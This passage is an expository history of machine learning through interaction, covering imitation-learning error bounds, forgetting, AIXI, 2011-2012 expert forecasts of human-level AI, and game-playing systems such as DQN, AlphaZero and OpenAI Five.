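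The usual theory of learning from examples assumes that test cases are independent and come from the same source as the training cases. If a face recogniser gets one photograph wrong, its chance of getting the next one right is unchanged. But if a car trained on a good driver's example steers slightly too far left, its next view of the road will be from too far left. The good driver was rarely in that position, so the training data contain few examples of how to get back. The car is now more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the situations in its training data.

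Let $\epsilon$ be the copied policy's error rate in situations that the expert gets into, and $T$ the number of decisions. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\hat\pi)$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the expected total costs of the copy and the expert, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

If errors didn't affect later decisions, the bound would be $T\epsilon$. At one error per 1,000 decisions over 1,000 decisions, this is 1, while the bound above is 1,000, so every decision could be wrong.

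The bound can be reached. Suppose a policy always gets the first of 1,000 decisions wrong and can never recover. Its measured error rate is 1 in 1,000, because it would make the other 999 decisions correctly in the expert's situations. But it never reaches those situations, so all 1,000 of its decisions are wrong. If the same error rate applied equally to every decision and the first error were permanent, the expected number of wrong decisions would be about 368.

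Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder example in which the expected number is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula describes a learner that goes off course after one error and returns after the next. With the same numbers, it gives about 284 errors. A learner that usually recovered within a few decisions would make only a few errors in total. So errors can grow quadratically, but whether they do depends on how hard mistakes are to undo.

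Ross and colleagues proposed a repair called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let this policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the earlier examples.
4. Train a new policy on all the examples, and repeat from step 2.

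They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the program learned a simple linear formula for steering from a shrunken image of the screen. With ordinary imitation, more laps of demonstration brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With one of Ross and Bagnell's earlier methods, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. After 15 rounds with DAgger, it never fell off.

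The team found a similar problem in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the ordinary copy had no examples of what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. With DAgger, Mario got stuck during training, and the expert's answers then showed the policy how to get out.

Errors had less effect on later steps in handwriting recognition. Ross and colleagues had a program read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%, because the previous guess was a small part of the program's input and a wrong guess changed the next problem very little.

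DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate that a policy can achieve in the situations visited during training. If $u$ is 5, the figure of 1,000 falls to about 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

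The method also needs an expert that can answer questions about strange situations, and a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes. The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the kart-racing game put a fallen kart back on the track. A robot in a workshop would have no such expert and could not make mistakes safely.

### Changing worlds and forgetting

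DAgger keeps all its old examples, and E3's proof assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. If they do change, old experience can be misleading. A learner then has to give that experience less weight, and risks forgetting something it will need again.

A very simple learner shows the trade-off. It keeps an estimate $w$ of some quantity and adjusts it after each observation $x$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(x - w).$$

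If a learner moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation, then after $k$ observations its earlier estimate has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$. Suppose the world changes and the learner then makes 50 observations. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the old estimate has a weight of about 0.5%, so the learner has adapted quickly but forgotten almost everything it knew before. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight is about 60%, so the learner remembers well but still relies mostly on outdated information. A cook who switches between gas and induction would keep separate estimates for the two cookers. A machine could do the same, but it would first have to recognise that there are two cookers.

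This problem is worse in neural networks, which store what they learn in the strengths of many connections. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it had learned them, and then on 17 involving the number two. It learned the second set but rapidly lost the first, whereas a child who learns to add two doesn't usually forget how to add one.

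Both sets of facts used the same connections, so each adjustment that reduced the error on the new facts also changed the answers to the old ones. Training didn't correct this because it no longer included the old facts. Mixing old examples with the new ones largely prevents this forgetting, but a machine that works for years would then have to store much of its past experience, retrain on it repeatedly, and work out which parts were still true.

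McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated forgetting only in particular networks trained with a particular method, so their result doesn't prove that every network has to forget. Brains are also networks with shared connections, and they manage continual learning fairly well. In 2012 no standard method gave machines a comparable ability, and continual learning remains an active research problem for today's language models.

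### The cost of generality

Learning requires assumptions. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled "yes" or "no" and must label ten new cases. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of correct answers. For every set on which its guesses score 8 out of 10, they score 2 out of 10 on the set with every answer flipped. If all the sets are equally likely, the learner averages 5, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

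David Wolpert proved that, averaged equally over all possible problems, every method of learning from examples does as well as every other. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), he and William Macready proved the same for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. A face recogniser does better than chance because its designers can assume that faces resemble one another.

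This rules out a learner without any assumptions, but it is weaker evidence against general machines than it might seem. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are patternless noise, on which people would also do no better than chance. A human-level machine needs assumptions that suit the world people live in, but these could be quite broad, such as that similar situations usually have similar outcomes, or that simple explanations are right more often than complicated ones.

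Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Majeed's thesis, used the assumption about simplicity to define an ideal general learner, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. If $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits, the total weight of the programs that fit a history $h$ is

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

A program that is ten bits longer therefore gets 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights, considering all possible later actions and observations. This one definition covers exploration, delayed reward and hidden state, because the calculation includes the value of any information an action might bring.

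No computer can carry out the calculation, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce the observed history and which run forever without doing so, and no program can do this in general. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and allows each of them $t$ steps. Its computing time per decision is on the order of $t \times 2^l$. Even with a limit of 100 bits, which is very short for a program, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

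Majeed describes existing proposals for general agents as usually either incomputable or intractable. He also says that what such an agent learns depends on its entire history, and no history ever repeats, so a policy worked out for one moment doesn't apply to the next. But AIXI, one of these proposals, has to cope with every computable world, which is far more than anyone expects of a person. The computation it needs therefore gives little indication of how much a human-level machine would need.

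### Moravec, Brooks and the skills of small children

Roboticists had reached a similar view from practical experience. Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities until people find them effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems difficult to people because they aren't especially good at it.

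The paradox describes the machines of its time and doesn't establish a general law. It can also be explained without evolution. Engineers could program chess because its rules were already written down, but they had no such rules for recognising a cup, because nobody can say how they do it. If that is the main obstacle, a machine that learned to see from examples might get past it. Moravec himself expected growing computer power to produce human-level machines within decades.

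In papers from 1986 onwards, Brooks argued that researchers should start with complete machines that sense and act in the real world, then add abilities one layer at a time. In one of his early robots, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander about, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and a higher layer could override those below it. The robot didn't need a detailed internal map, which might be wrong, because it could look again. Brooks thought that reasoning would be relatively easy to add once perception and movement worked.

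His robots coped with cluttered rooms better than many that planned every movement in advance, which supports the first part of his case. There was much less evidence for the claim that reasoning would follow easily. Engineers designed and tested each of the robots' layers, so the robots mostly didn't learn them.

Kristinn Thórisson, an Icelandic AI researcher, made this criticism in a 2014 interview, Muehlhauser's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. He grouped Brooks's approach with logical reasoning systems and nearly everything else in AI, because people build the parts of all of them by hand. To work independently after leaving the laboratory, a machine would have to identify worthwhile tasks, decide which inputs and outputs mattered, and train itself, all of which designers were still doing. It would also need to reuse old skills, set its own intermediate goals and judge its own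 methods. Thórisson was promoting his own alternative, so he may dismiss the others too broadly, but his list fairly describes what Stanley's and Watson's engineers did.

### Structure that a learner can exploit

Langford's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, use the keylock to prove that, in the worst case, the number of actions needed to explore must grow with the number of states. This implies that very large problems can't be solved. Langford objects that "the problems are solvable: we solve them every day", and concludes that the theory needs additional or different assumptions.

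In the lock example, a learner that can see its position needs an average of 11 attempts instead of 524,000, although the number of codes is the same. Kitchens also have plenty of structure. If each of the 30 objects stays put or moves independently of the others, a learner can keep track of 300 possible object-and-place pairs instead of $10^{30}$ arrangements. By 2012 researchers had proved better guarantees for worlds that divide into parts in this way, and for worlds where nearby states behave alike.

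Later work did something similar for problems with hidden state. Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that observations are informative enough to distinguish between different beliefs about the state. Two planners who start with different beliefs but see the same things will then soon agree, so old history hardly matters. Planning then takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial is about $10^{30}$, while the exponential $2^{1000}$ is about $10^{301}$. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, get the same kind of result from a weaker condition, and a computer can efficiently check how strongly a given problem satisfies it.

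Under these theorems, learning in an ordinary kitchen may still be tractable, but only if the learner exploits the kitchen's structure. Someone or something has to find that structure first, as Stanley's engineers did for desert roads.

Majeed proposes giving a general learner an abstraction, a map that treats many different histories as the same situation, much as a cook thinks about "chopping the onions" and not about each movement of her hand. He proves that a learner with a suitable abstraction can perform optimally in a very wide range of worlds. In most of his proofs, though, he assumes the abstraction already exists, and he offers mainly a collection of ideas for learning one from data.

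## The dates researchers drew from the gap in 2011 and 2012

The theorems about exploration, hidden state and forgetting show why learning through interaction was hard, but they don't predict when human-level AI would arrive. The best source of predicted dates from the period is Alexander Kruel's interview series, because many of the researchers he questioned explained their estimates.

### Kruel's question and who answered it

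Kruel asked each researcher for the years by which there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Nine of the replies were:

| Researcher | 10% | 50% | 90% | What the dates refer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | The same |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | The same |
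| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | The same |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | About 80% of human jobs |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | "Roughly human-level" machine intelligence |
| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 | The same as Rohrer |
| Tim Finin | In 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years | The same as Rohrer |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming |

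The years given for even odds of human-level AI run from 2020 to 2200, and some deserve little weight. Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, called his answers "wild-ass guesses". Littman, who works on reinforcement learning, later said he had chosen 2050 mostly as a joke. The best methods for a famous logic puzzle with $n$ variables take time proportional to $c^n$, and researchers had gradually lowered $c$. Littman had once plotted the decline and found that the trend would take $c$ below 1 in 2050. That would overturn what most computer scientists believe about hard problems, and he didn't put much trust in the graph.

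According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, Kruel interviewed 37 people, 20 of whom gave all three years. The median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The middle date is just far enough off to be fairly described as "decades away".

Those medians leave out some of the most sceptical respondents, who didn't name three years. Leo Pape, who worked on robotics and artificial curiosity, expected human-level AI to take at least several hundred years. Donald Loveland, an expert on automated theorem proving, thought a 50% chance of full replacements for humans was more than 100 years away. Michael Dyer thought mid-century was at least 50 years too early. Including them would have made the median later.

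However, a large share of the sample was trying to build general AI. AI Impacts classified 27 respondents whose answers were detailed enough, and counted ten as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers and four as neither. In the table, the four people whom Kruel introduced as working towards general AI (Loosemore, Anderson, Ozkural and Orseau) all gave even odds by 2032. The other five gave 2050 or later. Perhaps the first group knew more about the problem, but people who expect success soon are also more likely to choose such work.

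Kruel had no fixed method of choosing people. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and people readers suggested, and he also published answers from some who asked to take part. His email, reproduced on LessWrong, described an informal interview about "possible risks from artificial intelligence", which may have discouraged replies from researchers who found the subject silly. Eleven experts declined or didn't want their answers published. One of them called speculation about AI a waste of time, saying the field was stuck until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein had a new idea.

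Kruel also changed the question. In the first version he asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence" and explained that he was assuming no wars, no disasters, and beneficial political and economic development. In the second he asked about a machine roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, on much the same assumptions. Korb gave dates but called the assumptions unrealistic. Kruel later added "or better, perhaps unevenly" after a reader objected that the question seemed to require a machine to match people in every field. He wrote on LessWrong that he had twice asked its readers to refine the questions and had changed them both times.

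These changes matter for the argument about interaction. Pape answered the first version of the question and thought a roughly human-level machine had to have a body. Ozkural answered the second and said that solving problems in science and engineering required neither a robotic body nor a fully autonomous agent. The forecasts of "several hundred years" and 2030 differ partly because they were for different machines.

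### What they said about learning and the world

Rohrer came closest to connecting learning through interaction with a date. Kruel asked for a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. Rohrer knew of none, but said that a robot shown to learn from experience in "a complex and unstructured environment" would probably be an earlier milestone, perhaps 20 years before human-level AI.

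If the delay were exactly 20 years, Rohrer's three dates would put the robot at 2012, 2032 and 2052. That would mean he gave a 10% chance that it was about to appear and a 50% chance that it would exist by 2032. Rohrer didn't do this calculation, and he probably didn't intend his guesses to be that precise. But stating the forecast as a delay after the robot is useful, because it separates the time until machines can learn in this way from the time they then take to reach human level. He didn't specify how complex the environment had to be, so people can disagree about whether a robot has since met his condition.

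Littman was also asked whether a human-level machine could make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. He gave essentially no chance for hours or days and 1% for five years, which would at least allow some experimentation. Intelligence, he said, "involves experimenting with the world and seeing what works and what doesn't". He thought a model of the world might be excellent for proposing solutions, but only the world itself could show whether they worked. So he used the need for interaction to argue that progress after human-level AI would be slow. That need may also slow progress towards human-level AI, but he didn't say that he based his date of 2062 on it.

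John Tromp, who studied board games and algorithms, expected computers in his lifetime to master only well-defined, specialised tasks. He said research in science or engineering needed too much understanding of the real world and too much social interaction. He declined to predict anything more than about 40 years ahead. Tromp had some record as a forecaster: in late 2010 he won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a program at the board game Go, though he lost a match to a stronger program in early 2012. But Go is well defined and specialised, so the bet is little evidence of how well he could judge progress on tasks such as research.

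Two respondents used Watson to make the comparison. Dyer said that it could find the Wright brothers by looking for people whose names occurred near "Kitty Hawk", but couldn't read a child's story and explain why the characters acted as they did. Watson did more than match words, since it also had scorers for grammar and dates, but Dyer was right that it wasn't built to understand stories. Loveland's milestone was a "pure" learning program that won at *Jeopardy!*, and he put three question marks after it. He was apparently more interested in how a program had acquired its skill than in whether it won.

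John Laird, who studies the overall design of human-like minds, and Kristinn Thórisson also answered Kruel. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from IIIM, Thórisson's institute in Iceland, presents both as believing that AI's potential to control everything has limits. Both have drawn the comparison in later statements, though neither statement gives a date. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Thórisson contrasted hand-built AI with his own "constructivist" alternative, which grows largely by automated methods. Social Science Space's *Thinking About Thinking* (2022), which Laird co-wrote, describes programs that drive cars or play board games at world-champion level as each "exhaustively trained for a single task".

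Pat Hayes, another long-established AI researcher, refused to give dates because he thought "human-level" was meaningless. He said intelligence has too many parts to be measured on a single scale, as sea level is, and machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He expected a self-driving car to become a far better driver than any person without being anything like an artificial human. This is a good objection to giving a single date, but researchers can still forecast particular abilities. Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, shared part of Hayes's concern and dealt with it by asking when machines could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

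Several people who expected human-level AI soon also thought that a machine would have to learn from the world. Anderson said that a programming task was 1% about understanding programming and 99% about understanding the complicated reality it dealt with, and that computers would need a lot of experience of the real world to improve. Yet she gave even odds of human-level AI by 2026. Orseau thought that a question-answering machine forbidden to act couldn't learn by itself and might not get very clever in a reasonable time, and he gave even odds by 2032. Tromp had a similar view of what was missing, but didn't expect to live to see it added. So people who agreed that human-level AI needs interaction still disagreed about when it would arrive.

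### From difficulty to a date

If one task is harder than another, it will probably be finished later, but how much later also depends on how fast the work goes. Suppose a human-level machine takes 100 times as much work as Watson, which took about four years. At a constant rate of work, it would take 400 years. If the rate doubled every five years, it would take about 31 years, and if it doubled every two years, about 16. Even if the machine took 10,000 times as much work as Watson, it would take about 30 years with the rate doubling every two years.

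All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little the difficulty alone determines the date. A researcher who expects rapid growth can be wrong about the difficulty by a factor of 100 and miss the date by only about 13 years. For someone who expects a constant rate, the same mistake changes an estimate of 400 years to 40,000.

Computing power had grown roughly exponentially for decades, but that doesn't mean progress in AI had too. Ozkural, one of the optimists, warned that exponential growth in speed might bring only a linear increase in intelligence, which would be much closer to the constant-rate case.

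Learning through interaction also makes the rate depend on money. A robot that needed 10,000 dinners to learn to cook, at one dinner a day, would take more than 27 years. A thousand robots that pooled their experience perfectly could collect the same experience in ten days. Real robots would gain less from working in parallel, since kitchens differ and a robot may need to see the result of one attempt before choosing a useful next one. But anyone making a forecast in 2011 still needed some view of how many learners there would be, how fast simulated worlds would run and how much of the practice in them would carry over to the real world.

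Orseau and Ozkural at least separated building the learner from teaching it. Orseau hoped that researchers would know by 2025 that they had built the core of a general AI, and allowed another five to 20 years for engineering and for the machine's own learning. Ozkural thought training would be the most expensive part. He estimated that teaching a machine basic science would take ten years and $10 million, which he considered optimistic. Neither derived his figures from measurements, but their method shows that building and teaching would each need to be measured.

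Work on a known plan is easier to forecast than the arrival of a missing idea. If an essential idea has a 2% chance of turning up each year, it takes about 34 years to reach a 50% chance that someone has found it. At 1% a year, it takes about 69 years, and nobody had a good way to tell 1% from 2%. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman still considered human-level AI far away, but he was more confident about how much technical and conceptual work remained than about how long it would take. Trying to replicate results had also made him less impressed with neural networks, because they often worked only when many settings were in just the right range.

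### Narrow success as a first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that early successes did not show that human-level AI would follow. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a limited success is the first step towards a goal and that more steps of the same kind will eventually reach it. Dreyfus compared this to thinking that someone who climbs a hill will reach the sky if he keeps going.

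This is a good reply to anyone who concluded from Watson's victory alone that human-level AI was near. Dreyfus went further and said there was no reason to think AI was making progress towards its goal, or even that the goal was possible. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't establish that, since a first step can turn out to be on the right path. It also doesn't support "decades away", because human-level AI could still be near even if Watson's victory doesn't show it.

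A small calculation shows what "weak evidence" means here. Suppose someone in 2010 gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 25 years. She thought a victory like Watson's was 90% likely if it was going to arrive by then and 60% likely if it wasn't. After the match, her 20% should rise to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%.$$

If she thought the victory equally likely either way, her estimate should stay at 20%. In both cases she held most of her scepticism before the match, so she needs some other reason for it.

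There was also a case for giving the narrow successes more weight. Watson's architecture had moved to another question-answering contest within weeks, and the engineers from the driving races took their methods to Google. Hardware carried over even more easily. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games to train the neural network that won that year's main image-recognition contest. Success also attracts money. Anderson thought a program that truly understood language would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could speed up research in every field. Orseau estimated that it would take five to 20 years to get from a core to a human-level machine, assuming that many more people joined the work.

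All this would speed up progress, so researchers could think Watson itself was a dead end and still move their dates earlier because of it. How much earlier depends on what was limiting progress. Faster chips and more engineers help a great deal if the obstacle is computation or practice, but if it is an idea nobody has had, they help mainly by letting more people try more things.

Narrow programs could be enough to meet Nilsson's definition. Suppose there are 800 kinds of job, the definition requires programs for 640 of them, and each program takes 20 people four years, roughly as Watson did. The total is about 51,000 person-years, or five years for 10,000 engineers. This estimate is weak because it assumes that an ordinary job resembles *Jeopardy!*, with fixed rules, thousands of past examples and an immediate verdict on every answer. Many jobs are more like the unfamiliar kitchen. Programs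 for those jobs would have to learn on site, which makes them harder to build.

### The record of earlier predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested forecasters' skill using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. If experts knew something useful about the date, their predictions should agree with one another more than random guesses and differ from those of laypeople. They found that the experts contradicted each other widely, and that their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

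The median of Kruel's full answers is 2035, which is 23 years from 2012 and inside that range. Only two of the nine researchers in the table gave dates inside it, Ozkural at 18 years and Orseau at 20, so the median doesn't show how much the individuals disagreed. The median also may not be independent confirmation of the range. AI Impacts reports that 27 of Kruel's respondents are included in a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, under an earlier name, sponsored the database that Armstrong and Sotala used.

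Armstrong and Sotala also gave reasons to expect poor predictions about human-level AI. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback and can divide a problem into parts, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2050 may never find out whether the prediction was right, and in 2012 nobody could list all the parts of the problem.

This evidence counts against the sceptics' dates as well as the optimists'. Only forecasts of early arrival could have failed by 2012, so the failures on record don't show that late forecasts were better. If researchers have little skill at predicting the date, they should widen their range in both directions. Korb left 450 years between his 10% and 90% dates, and Orseau left 83. Loosemore left only ten, ending in 2025, which has passed without general agreement that a human-level machine exists.

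## Programs that learned games by playing them, 2013 to 2020

In December 2013, the last year of Kruel's interviews, DeepMind researchers published the first strong evidence that one learning method could master many tasks by trial and error. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a neural network that learned seven old video games from only the screen image, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. With the same design and settings for every game, it beat all earlier learning methods on six games and a human expert on three.

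The one older success of this kind was TD-Gammon, which had become superhuman at backgammon some twenty years earlier by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice produce varied positions whether or not the learner explores. Combining this sort of learning with neural networks could also make the estimates diverge, so most researchers had gone back to simpler formulas.

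### Deep Q-learning, one update at a time

The method that Mnih and colleagues used is called deep Q-learning. The learner estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. Given correct values, a good policy is just to take the action with the highest one. Correct values also have to agree with each other:

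$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The learner starts with arbitrary estimates and moves each one a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards agreement:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the estimate for "move left" is 2.0. The learner moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best estimate on the next screen is 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is $2.0 + 0.1 \times 1.7 = 2.17$. If no brick had broken, the target would have been 2.7 and the estimate would still have risen, to 2.07, because the move led to a screen with a high estimate. The method handles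 credit assignment through many such updates, which spread the value of breaking a brick back to the earlier movements that made it possible.

No computer could store a separate estimate for every possible screen, so a neural network computes them. An update then adjusts the network's connections to bring its output closer to the target, which also changes its estimates for similar screens. The full procedure was:

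1. Shrink the last four screen images to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feed them to the network. A single image would not show which way the ball was moving.
2. Take the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
3. Store the situation, action, reward and next situation in a memory that holds the latest million frames.
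4. Draw 32 stored experiences at random and update the network on them.
5. Repeat, for 10 million frames in total.

Experience replay, which trains the program on past experiences drawn at random, kept the learning stable. Without it, the program would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and a program that currently favoured moving left would train almost entirely on what happens on the left of the screen. Replay also limits the kind of forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen had found. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's account of the later and larger study, reports that switching replay off made the scores much worse.

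The DeepMind team also made some engineering choices, but unlike Stanley's road-edge filters, these applied to all the games. During training, for example, the team counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring.

### Forty-nine games and Montezuma's Revenge

The larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and covered 49 games. Its network, DQN, trained on 200 million frames of each game. Lake, Ullman and colleagues calculate in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that this equals about 924 hours, or 38 days, of non-stop play per game. The professional games tester who served as the human standard had about two hours of practice.

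DQN reached human level on 29 of the 49 games, with human level defined as at least 75% of the tester's score on a scale where random play counts as 0%. It beat the tester on 47% of the games, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

DQN's best-known failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which it scored nothing. The player earns no points until he has climbed down ladders, avoided a rolling skull and picked up a key. As in the two-button lock, a learner that acts at random almost never gets that far. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got much better results by starting practice games from saved points in a person's play, which left the hardest exploration to the person.

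DQN did poorly at Frostbite for a related reason. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, which requires reaching a series of intermediate goals. DQN got less than 10% of the tester's score, though improved versions later reached 83% and then 96%.

DeepMind (2020) reported that every earlier program of this type had failed at four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Its new program, Agent57, beat the human standard on all 57 games in the usual test set. Agent57 gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a separate controller set how much it explored in each game. Better exploration therefore solved the problem in these games, about five years after the *Nature* study, although a program in an emulator can fail any number of times without harm.

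### Self-play and search

Four years after John Tromp lost his Go match, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

These programs combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network looks at a position and produces a probability $P$ for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then repeatedly follows the most interesting line of play. Leaving out a factor that hardly changes, it picks the move with the highest

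$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result in the search so far, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of tries for all moves together. Suppose $N = 100$. Move A has $Q = 0.55$, $P = 0.6$ and 79 tries, which gives 0.625. Move B has $Q = 0.45$, $P = 0.3$ and only 14 tries, which gives 0.65. The search looks at B next, although A seems better, because it knows less about B.

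After hundreds of search steps, the move tried most often is usually better than the one the network would have chosen alone. Training therefore adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better training examples, and the cycle repeats.

Self-play also avoids the problem of Montezuma's Revenge. An untrained program playing itself wins about half its games, so it gets useful feedback from the start, and its opponent improves at the same rate.

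AlphaZero's search needed a perfect model of the game, because it had to work out which position would follow each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learned the model as well. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a "hidden state". Another predicts how an action will change that list and what reward will follow, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual result. MuZero needs to predict only what matters for choosing actions, not the next picture in detail. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on the Atari games.

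In Majeed's terms, MuZero plans with a model it has learned. Engineers no longer had to supply the model, which had been one of the main things they provided, although MuZero still needed the real game to practise in.

### OpenAI Five and the cost in experience

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Players see only part of the map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a set of five cooperating neural networks, beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI said the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months of training, by running many games at once.

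A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would play for about four years in total, so OpenAI Five had the experience of more than 10,000 such careers. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's Go training at 21 million games, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day. *Thousands of AI Authors* guesses that Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games in his life.

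These numbers support the worry that machines need far too much experience, but this mattered little in a game, because nobody was hurt in the 45,000 years of play and most of the cost was computing. The programming still took a sizeable team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 people as the main developers of OpenAI Five, slightly fewer than Watson's core team.

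### What the games supplied

Each Atari game needed its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the design and training procedure were the same for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. AlphaZero likewise had separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Learning also stopped when training ended, so a finished network did not change as it played.

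The games also provided a perfect simulator, since the emulator was the environment. The learner could start again after any mistake, and the game kept score. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that physical robots often can't learn this way because it is hard to keep a half-trained robot safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Some researchers later trained policies in simulation and moved them to robots, but this requires building a good enough simulator.

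### Small changes to a learned game

A program that has learned how Breakout works should cope when the paddle sits a few pixels higher. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested this with A3C, a successor to DQN. After training on the standard game, A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle, or 11.1 when it also received information about the objects on the screen. The paper's own program, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.4.

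This test became a popular example of brittleness, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had per game, and Kansky and colleagues don't give its score on the standard game. It may have played poorly even with the paddle in its usual position.

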